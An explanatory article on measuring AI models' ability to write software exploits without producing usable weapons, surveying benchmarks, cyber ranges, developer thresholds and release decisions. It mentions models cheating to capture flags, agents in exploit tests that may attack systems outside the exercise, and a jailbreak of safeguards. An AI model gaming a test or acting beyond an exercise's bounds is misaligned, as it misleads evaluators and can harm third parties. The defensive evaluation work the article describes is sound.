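# Measuring AI Exploit-Writing Ability Without Producing Usable Weapons

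## What is an exploit, and why is it hard to measure the skill of writing one safely?

An exploit is code or input that turns a mistake in software into a security breach, such as running a program on someone else's computer without permission. Security researchers write exploits to find out how serious a mistake is, while criminals and spies write them to break in. The work has long demanded rare skill, but AI models can now do a good part of it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expect it to need "dramatically less specialist expertise" as the strongest models spread. Developers, governments and researchers all want to know how good a given model is at writing exploits, but this is hard to measure safely because a model passes the most direct test by writing a working attack.

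### From a flaw to an exploit

Imagine a photo viewer used by millions of people. Every picture file begins by stating the picture's size, and the viewer uses that size without checking it. A file that states a false size can make the viewer write picture data past the space it set aside, over memory it was using for something else. The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, because it could let someone do what the software is meant to prevent. So far nobody has used it. An attacker who notices it may not find a way to use it, and the viewer's maker can fix it without ever learning whether anyone could have.

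Suppose someone makes a picture file with a false size, and the viewer crashes when it opens the file. That file is a trigger input, which research papers usually call a proof of concept or a proof of vulnerability. The viewer's developers can use it to confirm the flaw, trace it, and later check that the repair works. An attacker can do little more with it than cause a nuisance. Cheng and colleagues point out that such an input proves a bug is reproducible or reachable, but doesn't show whether anyone could use the bug to do harm.

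Most of the difficulty comes after the crash, because a crash leaves rubbish in the overwritten memory, while an attacker wants to control what is written and where. With enough work, an attacker might build a different picture that makes the viewer leak memory that should be out of reach, or that changes one value they choose. Partial control of this kind is called an exploit primitive. It doesn't breach anything by itself, but it gives defenders a reason to prioritize the flaw over the many bugs that can only cause crashes.

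To build the exploit, the attacker combines primitives until opening the picture runs a program of the attacker's choice. In *ExploitGym*, a set of exploit-writing tests on real flaws, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe the same process, from a small memory error through stronger and stronger primitives to a concrete result such as reading forbidden files. They argue that this is hard because the exploit writer can't rely on reading the source code alone, but must also work out how memory is arranged while the program runs and craft an input that fits tight constraints. Working exploits also differ in quality. One that succeeds every time is worth far more than one that succeeds now and then, because an attacker may get only one attempt.

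Defenders can also use the finished exploit to judge how severe the flaw is, decide which repairs come first, and check whether their other protections hold. An attacker could use the same file to break in, which is why Wang and colleagues call exploitation "inherently dual-use".

These stages matter for measurement because a test that stops at an early one, such as crashing the program, can give the same score to two models that differ widely at a later one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an internal test in which models looked for flaws in open-source software and tried to build on them. Mythos 5.1 and the less specialised Claude Opus 5 both made at least some progress in about 79 percent of trials, but Mythos 5.1 seized control of the program's execution on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4.

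### Mitigations, zero-days and patched flaws

To turn a crash into an exploit, an attacker usually has to get past mitigations, which are general defences that make flaws harder to exploit without repairing them. The operating system can load the photo viewer at a different place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to use. The viewer can keep a secret value next to sensitive data and shut down if that value changes. A sandbox can confine the viewer, so an attacker who takes it over still cannot reach the rest of the machine. Each of these defences typically forces the attacker to find another primitive. A test with mitigations switched off therefore measures an easier skill than breaking into a well-maintained computer.

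An exploit's danger also depends on who knows about the flaw. While the viewer's maker is unaware of it, the flaw is called a zero-day. No patch exists, so every copy of the program is open to attack. Researchers who find a zero-day normally practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and waiting to publish until a fix is ready. Once the fix is out, the flaw is called a patched flaw.

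A patch protects only the machines where somebody installs it. A laptop that has sat in a drawer for a year still runs the old code, as does a hospital workstation that cannot take updates without the supplier's approval, and the exploit still works on both. The patch can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. An exploit for a patched flaw is much less dangerous than one for a zero-day, and it gets less dangerous as updates spread, but the evaluator who holds it cannot control how fast that happens.

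### Who uses the scores, and for what

Developers use measurements of exploit-writing ability to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ties these decisions to levels of capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only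 a broad goal.

The evidence behind these judgments often falls well short of what the definition describes. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes the company as planning for each new model as though it could reach High. OpenAI's figures came from capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which players prove success by retrieving a secret string. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. The steep rise is a fair reason to prepare, but capture-the-flag targets are mostly small programs with planted flaws, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model could attack hardened systems.

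In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the preliminary Astra results and a separate security incident as its reasons. Ruling out an ability is harder than proving it with a successful test, because a failure may only mean that the model ran out of time or lacked a tool. A developer can therefore end up acting on suspicion.

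Anthropic sets its cyber thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's law on frontier AI transparency. The July version of its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2. The company ran its cyber tests with the filters for dangerous requests switched off to see the model's underlying ability.

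Google DeepMind's counterpart is its Frontier Safety Framework, one of twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, says that every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that such frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a developer should specify which attackers it has in mind, from novices to established hacking groups, and what skills and tools an attack would take. These details affect how to read any exploit score, because a model that writes a working exploit only under expert guidance may save a professional a week of work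 but be no use to a beginner.

The best-known release decision based on exploit-writing ability came from people's judgment of what the model had done, not from a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic published the test results of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, without making the model generally available. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing; TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 150 and SC Media at about 200. According to Cheng and colleagues, the testers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into primitives and chain those into complete attacks, and less about its skill at finding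 flaws. A footnote in Anthropic's account states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

Anthropic now releases each such model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cyber safeguards. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Which requests are blocked depends partly on the stages described above. Since Fable 5.1, the public version will look for flaws in source code, but the filters still block work that looks like an attack.

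Governments also act on such evidence. In the summer of 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned in July with a new filter that stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do without its filters, which only tests of the unfiltered model can measure.

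Some governments also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where a model can attempt a whole attack, and Anthropic reported the results alongside its own. Government organisations also tested Mythos Preview, and OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on Astra. These testers give the public a check on companies that would otherwise assess their own models, though they still rely on the developers for access.

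### The dilemma

To reach OpenAI's Critical level, a model must be able to write working zero-day exploits against many hardened, critical systems. The obvious test is to ask it for some. If it succeeds, the evaluator has attacks on software the world depends on, and no patches exist for the flaws they exploit.

Anthropic ran a version of this test on Mythos Preview, having it search for new zero-days and then build exploits for them, and decided to hold the model back because of the result. This kind of direct test is the most convincing one available, but Cheng and colleagues describe such evaluations as qualitative, meaning they show what a model can do without measuring it precisely. Models that search different software face different tasks, and once a developer fixes a flaw, nobody can repeat the original search. Public exploit benchmarks would have given cleaner numbers, but none was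 hard enough for the model at the time.

The alternative is a proxy task, which is safer or easier to score than writing a full exploit. An evaluator can ask only for an input that triggers the flaw, but this does not test whether the model can turn a crash into control of the program, the step at which the strongest models outperform the rest. An exploit for an invented target does not threaten real systems, but such targets are usually smaller and simpler than a browser or an operating system. Patched flaws in real software make the test more realistic, but the model usually starts from a flaw that somebody else found, its training data may include a published exploit, and a working exploit still threatens machines that have not been updated. Partial credit for primitives measures progress in more detail but cannot show that the model would have finished the exploit. Sealing the exploit,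 so that others can check it exists without reading it, limits who can misuse it but also leaves fewer people able to find mistakes in the test.

Which gap is acceptable depends on the decision. Evidence that a model can build primitives may be enough to justify putting filters on its public version. Claiming that the model falls short of Critical requires far more evidence, because the model might be able to do what the test left out.

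### Three separate hazards

The most obvious danger is that the exploit could leak, someone could steal it, or a researcher could publish it too early. This danger is greatest for a zero-day and shrinks as patches reach more machines. Limiting who sees the exploit and getting the flaw fixed both reduce the risk.

The test materials are a hazard even if no model ever passes. A realistic task may include a vulnerable version of a program, a trigger input and a description of the flaw, all of which would help a person write the exploit by hand. Automatic scoring also requires a program that reliably detects whether an exploit worked, and someone could use that same program to train a model to write better exploits. Withholding only the finished exploits does not prevent this. But if developers keep the test materials secret too, outsiders cannot rerun the test or find its errors.

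Another risk comes from the agent, an AI model that works over many steps with tools such as a command line. In an exploit test the agent is told to break into something, often with its safeguards disabled, and it may attack a system outside the exercise. The remedy is to isolate and monitor the test environment, because even perfect protection of the files would not prevent such an attack. This risk is no longer theoretical. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

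## What can be learned from tasks that never call for a working exploit?

Evaluators can reduce these hazards by never asking for an exploit. They can quiz a model about hacking, or have it search code for flaws, crash a program on purpose, or repair one. A failing score on such a proxy task is reassuring if nobody can write exploits without the skill it tests, and a passing score is alarming if exploit writing takes little else. No published task comes close to meeting the second condition, and the best-known task that roughly meets the first is now largely too easy for the best models.

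### Knowledge questions

The safest proxy is an exam, such as *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to resist training, reports that the set has 3,668 questions and was written partly because earlier tests of dangerous abilities were private and narrow.

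This exam produces only a list of chosen answers, which is no use to an attacker. A high score doesn't show that a model can write an exploit, because controlling a memory error takes trial and error as well as knowing what one is. Li and colleagues also proposed an "unlearning" method that lowers a model's score on the questions while preserving its general abilities. Even then, a low score doesn't rule out much, because an agent that has lost a textbook fact may still be able to work it out from the source code it is given. Writing exploits therefore requires some background knowledge, but probably not the particular facts on any exam.

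### Finding flaws

Searching real code for flaws is closer to what attackers do, but it doesn't necessarily show how well a model can exploit them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview supports this. The model was clearly better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but Epoch AI could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. However, Project Glasswing had also put up to $100 million in credits into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos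 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Someone can write exploits without finding flaws, because public advisories describe thousands of them. An attacker who wants a zero-day has to find a flaw or have someone else find one. In both cases, knowing about the flaw is not enough to produce a working exploit.

A search for vulnerabilities produces descriptions of flaws, and the danger of each description depends mostly on whether anyone has fixed the flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects and confirmed 25 zero-days between them. Both models are now well behind the frontier. A skilled attacker could start work from the report of any one of these flaws, so a test that involves no exploit can produce more dangerous material than an exploit for a flaw that nearly everyone patched years ago.

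### Triggering a known flaw

CyberGym's main task, which became the standard proxy in this field, is narrower. Wang, Shi and colleagues took 1,507 flaws in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of random inputs and logs the failures. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code from before the repair and a description, typically about two dozen words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try repeatedly and see the result of each attempt.

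To score the result, the evaluators run the input on two copies of the program, one from just before the patch and one from just after. Both copies contain sanitizers, checks that stop the program and report an error when it misuses memory. The input passes only if it sets off a sanitizer in the unpatched copy but not in the patched one. In the photo viewer example, a picture that crashes only the unpatched copy has almost certainly triggered the bug caused by the missing size check, because the patch added that check. If the picture crashes both copies, it fails because it has triggered a different bug.

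The task looked hard in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, at 17.9 percent, and GPT-5 reached 22.0 percent on a sample of 300 tasks when allowed to reason at length. *CyberGym Benchmark*, a wiki page that collects results, lists much higher scores by May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.6 percent, Mythos Preview at 83.1 percent and MDASH, Microsoft's agent system for finding flaws, at 88.45 percent. By November, scores above 80 percent were common on CyberGym and similar leaderboards for both open and closed models, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

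Scores can't go much higher than that. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and calls the benchmark "essentially saturated". It also suspects that unclear instructions cause some of the remaining failures, since frontier models crash the program in at least 95 percent of tasks if any crash counts. The security company depthfirst warns in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the difference between 90 and 95 percent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than a gain in skill.

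The two-copy rule can also reject good answers. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the parts of Chrome and Firefox that run web pages' code. It then applied a similar rule to 464 successes that had been confirmed by other means, and the rule rejected 204 of them. In one case the agent had triggered the right flaw, but the patched kernel still crashed because of a closely related one. The figure probably overstates the problem for CyberGym, because CyberGym's rule rejects an input only if a sanitizer fires on the fixed program, while the *SEC-bench Pro* version also rejects it if that program merely ends with an error code. Most of the rejected successes came from the strongest agents, so a developer who relied on such a rule could underestimate its best model.

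Their own method runs each input on a third copy, the latest version of the software, and has a language model judge whether the crash matches the intended flaw. These judgments agreed closely with human review. On this benchmark GPT-5.5 triggered 58 percent of the flaws, with 77 percent on Linux and under half on each browser engine. The agents received the relevant source files, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but no description of the flaw itself. Lee, Zhang and colleagues' *SEC-bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of 200 flaws from the same group, gave agents more help by providing the sanitizer's report of the crash they had to reproduce. The best agent still succeeded on only 18.0 percent.

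An exploit for a memory flaw must first trigger the flaw, so a model that can't trigger such flaws can't exploit them either, unless someone gives it a triggering input. In 2025, the best agents failed about four in five CyberGym tasks, which was decent evidence that their ability to exploit memory flaws was limited. CyberGym scores no longer provide evidence of such a limit. Even in 2025, the evidence covered only memory errors in C and C++ programs. A model that was poor at those could still have been able to exploit logic mistakes in websites, which don't set off sanitizers.

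Models trigger many flaws that they cannot go on to exploit, so success at triggering a flaw does not show that a model can write a working exploit. Wang, Shi and colleagues left exploitation to future work because they judged that it needs finer checks than whether a program crashed. ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym, tests exploitation.

The inputs these tests ask for are fairly harmless. Developers had patched every CyberGym flaw at least three months before it entered the set, and OSS-Fuzz already held a trigger input for each. A new trigger input would at most give an attacker a head start against a machine without the update. The risk is greater when an agent misses the intended flaw and hits one that hasn't been fixed. In the CyberGym experiments, 759 inputs crashed the fixed version of a program, and 35 of those also crashed the latest version. Those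 35 led to nine zero-days that had been in the code for an average of 969 days. The team reported these to the maintainers and said it would withhold the inputs until a patch appeared or 90 days had passed. The SEC-bench Pro runs also found previously unknown flaws, including a way out of a browser engine's sandbox that earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. Anyone who runs a trigger test on real software should be ready for coordinated disclosure, even if every flaw in the test is old.

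### Writing patches

Patching is the most attractive proxy for safety, because the model's output makes software safer, but it is also the hands-on task least like exploitation. A programmer can repair the photo viewer by adding a size check, without knowing how memory is arranged at the moment of the crash, let alone how to control it. An attacker, meanwhile, doesn't need to repair anything. Skill at patching is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for writing exploits, although both draw on a general ability to read code.

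Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, put patching in the same test as finding and triggering. Their benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 projects. In the full version, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no description of the flaw. It must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and write a patch. The checks come in four stages:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
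2. The agent's patch stops that crash.
3. The project's own tests still pass, so the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.
4. The patch also stops the crash from the trigger input on record, which indicates whether the agent found the flaw that the testers had in mind.

An agent that passes the first three stages counts as successful. In an easier version, the agent receives the trigger input and crash report and only has to write the patch.

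GPT-5.4 patched 87.1 percent of flaws in the easier version. In the full version, it produced a crash in 67.9 percent of tasks and cleared three stages in 65.9 percent. Finding and triggering the flaws was the hard part, since once it had a crash it nearly always had a fix. The budget also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared three stages in 37.9 percent of tasks with a $10 limit on each and in 62.6 percent without one. A low score under a tight budget is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who can spend more could do.

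Only 22.2 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts cleared the fourth stage. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to agents finding other flaws in the same code. They note that every flaw included in the benchmark was public and fixed beforehand, but the other flaws that agents find may not have been. Any of those still present in a current release is a zero-day, and the agent has written an input that triggers it. The patches pose little danger unless one for an unfixed flaw leaks. They also need review, because a few stopped the crash where it appeared without fixing the underlying mistake.

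### Should evaluators measure defence instead?

Some researchers think the field has put too much effort into measuring attacks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, from the company Collinear AI, argue that an agent able to break into software may still be unable to secure it. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to close every hole and keep the program working. They give the example of a file server that lets outsiders read private files through several functions. The defender must repair every one, and cannot just switch off downloads. They say attack tests multiplied first because a crash or a captured flag proves that an attack worked, whereas blocking one attack does not prove that a repair is complete.

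The benchmark has 250 tasks, built by planting new flaws in real open-source projects, and covers 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The agent gets a description of what the system does and what threats it faces, but not of what is wrong or where. A patch passes if it blocks the testers' exploits and the program still works. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1 percent of the time on a single attempt. The range of weaknesses is an advantage over CyberGym and similar benchmarks, which cover only memory errors. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which also tests finding and patching flaws, had a top score of 80.36 percent in November, from a model called Wonder.

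This is a good argument for measuring defence, but a poor one for measuring it in place of offence. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues want to know whether defensive abilities keep pace with offensive ones, which requires measuring both. A developer deciding whether its model has reached OpenAI's Critical level also needs to know what the model could do to a hardened system, and a patching score doesn't measure that.

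Ranking models by their patching scores can misidentify the better attacker. In the first round of CyberGym-E2E tests, on 615 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was the worst of the five entrants at patching (58.5 percent) and the best at producing crashes (30.2 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, patched 77.4 percent and produced crashes on 18.1 percent.

In a second example, the software around the model lowered its score. Endor Labs, a security company, found that Claude Fable 5 produced a secure fix in only 19.0 percent of its tasks, despite strong results on offensive tests. When Compagna (2026) reran the model on the same 200 tasks in a different harness, Cursor, it scored 29 percent, the best result on the company's main leaderboard. Much of the apparent weakness came from the original harness. Safety filters can also lower scores. CWE-bench counts an attempt as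 a failure if the model's filter blocks the task, so strict filters can make a capable model look less capable.

Measuring defence still involves exploits, but the people who build the test write them instead of the model. To check that a patch works, the CWE-bench team had to write exploits for the flaws it planted, and it has published the checking programs for 100 of the tasks. This is fairly safe because the exploits target flaws that exist only in the benchmark's own copies of the software.

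## What do invented targets measure?

A patched flaw still threatens every machine that nobody has updated. Evaluators can avoid that danger by asking for an exploit against a synthetic target, a program or network that exists only for the test. They could write a tiny photo viewer, deliberately leave out the size check and run it on one isolated computer, so that a leaked exploit would have no real target. A model that takes over this viewer has gone from a trigger input to control of a program, which is further than finding, crashing or patching tasks go.

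Parts of the exploit can still be useful elsewhere. The invented viewer runs on an ordinary operating system, with the same mitigations that protect real programs. A textbook method for getting past them gives attackers nothing new, but a new method might also work against a real photo viewer. Somebody could also use the record of a successful run to train another model. Both risks grow as the target becomes more realistic.

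Tests on invented software are worth running because some of the skill they measure carries over to real software. A model that can work out how memory is arranged in a 200-line viewer has part of what it needs to exploit a commercial one, where it would face far more code, more mitigations and a flaw that nobody planted. It is hard to tell how large that part is from the small program alone, so evaluators have kept building bigger and better-defended targets.

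### Capture the flag

The early synthetic targets for AI models came from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a flag where a player can reach it only by making the system do something it shouldn't. With the invented viewer, the flag might be in a file on the same computer that the viewer has no reason to open. A player who sends in a picture and gets back the contents of that file has broken the viewer's security.

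Converting such a task into a test for AI takes little work. Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, gives the model a goal, details of the environment, instructions for using tools such as a command line, and a limited number of interactions. The model passes if the flag, usually a long random string, appears in one of its commands, in a command's output or in its own text. A program can check this instantly, without an expert, and the model can't guess the string or pass by falsely claiming success. However, a pass shows only that the model obtained the flag, and models have sometimes done so by cheating.

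Two public collections of tasks from 2024 became the usual benchmarks. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University, has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. *NYU CTF Bench*, by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues at New York University, has 200 tasks from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of CSAW, the university's annual competition. Both cover a mix of skills, including codebreaking, recovering hidden data and taking programs apart to see how they work. Only some of the tasks require writing an exploit, so a model can score higher on either collection without getting better at writing exploits.

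Cybench's main innovation was to report how long the first team to solve each task took during the competition. These times run from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In the original experiments the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 percent of the tasks without hints, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The 11-minute threshold is easier to interpret than a percentage, but the human times are rough. Each comes from the fastest of many teams, and that team may have spent hours of that time on something else.

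The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures human effort more directly on its own private set of small hacking tasks. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses these times to calculate the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this figure was doubling every 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

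By then the public collections were almost too easy to be useful. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all the Cybench tasks it tried, given 30 attempts at each. According to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his agents beat all the public hacking benchmarks within four weeks. His team already considered these tests "totally saturated" in late 2025. Armadin's business is AI hacking, so Slater has a reason to talk up its agents, but evaluators without that motive saw much the same thing a few months later.

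AISI's private tasks didn't stay difficult for much longer. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts. It also solved the six longest tasks in the timed set on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. It was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which is a small budget for such work. AISI keeps the limit because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit lets AISI keep comparing models, but the results understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could get from them.

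Small tasks have also stopped separating strong models from stronger ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 and 85 percent. The gap was much wider on AISI's hardest network, where Astra won every run it finished and Sol never won.

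The competition format was limited even before models mastered it. A task has to be solvable in a day or two, so the program is usually short. The player also knows that it contains a flaw, which *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls a "presumption of guilt". In an attack on a real company, most of the machines may have no flaw that the attacker can use, and time spent on those is wasted.

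### Planted flaws

Putting an artificial flaw into a real program, as CWE-bench does, solves the problem of size. The agent has to work with the complex code of a working application, but its exploit fails against the version that everyone else runs. The exploit isn't quite as harmless as one for a toy program, because what the agent learned about controlling the real program's memory might help with a genuine flaw of the same type.

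The modern practice goes back to *LAVA* (2016), by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, which automated the planting of bugs. They wanted to compare bug-finding tools, but couldn't tell what share of the bugs a tool had found, because nobody knew how many a real program contained. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. In a photo viewer, that might be a comment stored inside the picture file. LAVA then adds code so that one particular value in the comment makes the viewer access memory it shouldn't. Every planted bug comes with an input that triggers it, so evaluators know the bug is real and reachable.

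The team planted thousands of flaws in eight programs. They tried two bug-finding tools, one that feeds in random inputs and one that reasons about the paths through the code, and both found some of the flaws but missed many. Flaws made by a recipe resemble one another, however, and LAVA's were typically triggered by one exact value. Within a few years, other researchers had built tools that were very good at finding such values. Those tools found nearly all the flaws in LAVA's best-known test set, which made the set a poor guide to how well they would find mistakes that programmers make by accident.

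DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, used planted flaws on a much larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final with systems that had to work without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source projects, and the systems scored points mainly by producing inputs that triggered the flaws and patches that removed them. The finalists together found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote patches for 11.

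A success rate can be calculated only for the planted flaws, because no one knows how many genuine ones are still hidden in the code. The 18 genuine finds are still valuable evidence, because a system could in principle find planted flaws by noticing code that looks out of place, and that doesn't work on a mistake that has been part of the project all along. The systems found one genuine flaw for every three planted ones, so they were clearly doing more than spotting what the organisers had inserted.

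Those 18 finds were also zero-days, even though the teams' systems made them in a contest about artificial flaws. The organisers had to report them to the projects' maintainers through coordinated disclosure. Planting flaws in real code makes the intended answers safe, but systems can still find real flaws, much as agents working on CyberGym's old, patched flaws found new ones. The contest also tests only the early part of exploit-writing, because an input that triggered a flaw was enough to score.

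### From programs to networks

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to find out which machines exist, take over one, collect passwords or other means of access from it and move on to the next. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks but found them unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. It then began building its own cyber ranges, with several operating systems and realistic connections between machines.

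Testers had a second reason to look at whole attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk of real operations. The observation seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if a model can't combine the steps, its scores on the separate steps overstate the danger. In either case, evaluators need to test whether models can combine the steps.

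AISI's range "The Last Ones" is such a test. It imitates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. The test counts completed steps, so a model that never finishes can still show improvement. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving at that limit.

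Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office computing part of the range, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery. AISI reported that a later version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved.

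The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack weak company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Ranges have another limitation as tests of exploit-writing. An intruder who finds a password in a file doesn't need to take over a program's memory, and real intruders often need only stolen passwords and careless settings. Capture-the-flag designers can rule out such shortcuts, as Irregular does by building exploitation tasks that exclude alternatives such as logging in with someone else's credentials. To be realistic, a range has to allow these shortcuts, so its score reflects overall skill at intrusion, which may involve a lot of exploit-writing or hardly any.

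A range also needs a thorough reset between attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. RAND presents this as a warning about real victims who clean up only part of an intrusion, but in a test, the leftover progress would inflate the second model's score.

### Adding defences

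PACEbench was an early attempt to make invented networks harder to attack. It places real, publicly known flaws in artificial surroundings. Liu and colleagues divided its 32 challenges into four groups. Seventeen have one flawed machine, as in capture the flag. Seven have several machines, and most of these seven include fully patched decoys. In five "chained" challenges, the agent can reach some machines only by first taking over others. In the last three, a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests to a website, protects the flawed machine.

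The firewalls were the latest stable versions of widely used products with no publicly known flaws, so the agent had to discover a new way past them. None of the seven models did so in five attempts at each challenge. Most of their successes came against single machines. Liu and colleagues concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". That conclusion was bold even in 2025, because the seven included small, cheap models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose failures are poor evidence about what the best models can do. Success would also have created a problem, because a technique that defeats a current firewall in an invented network should also defeat it on real websites.

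AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced the institute's newest range on 1 December as its hardest to date, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. In the earlier ranges, the designers had built in a weak path for the model to find and follow. In Zero Energy, they tried to build a secure network and didn't know whether anyone could break into it.

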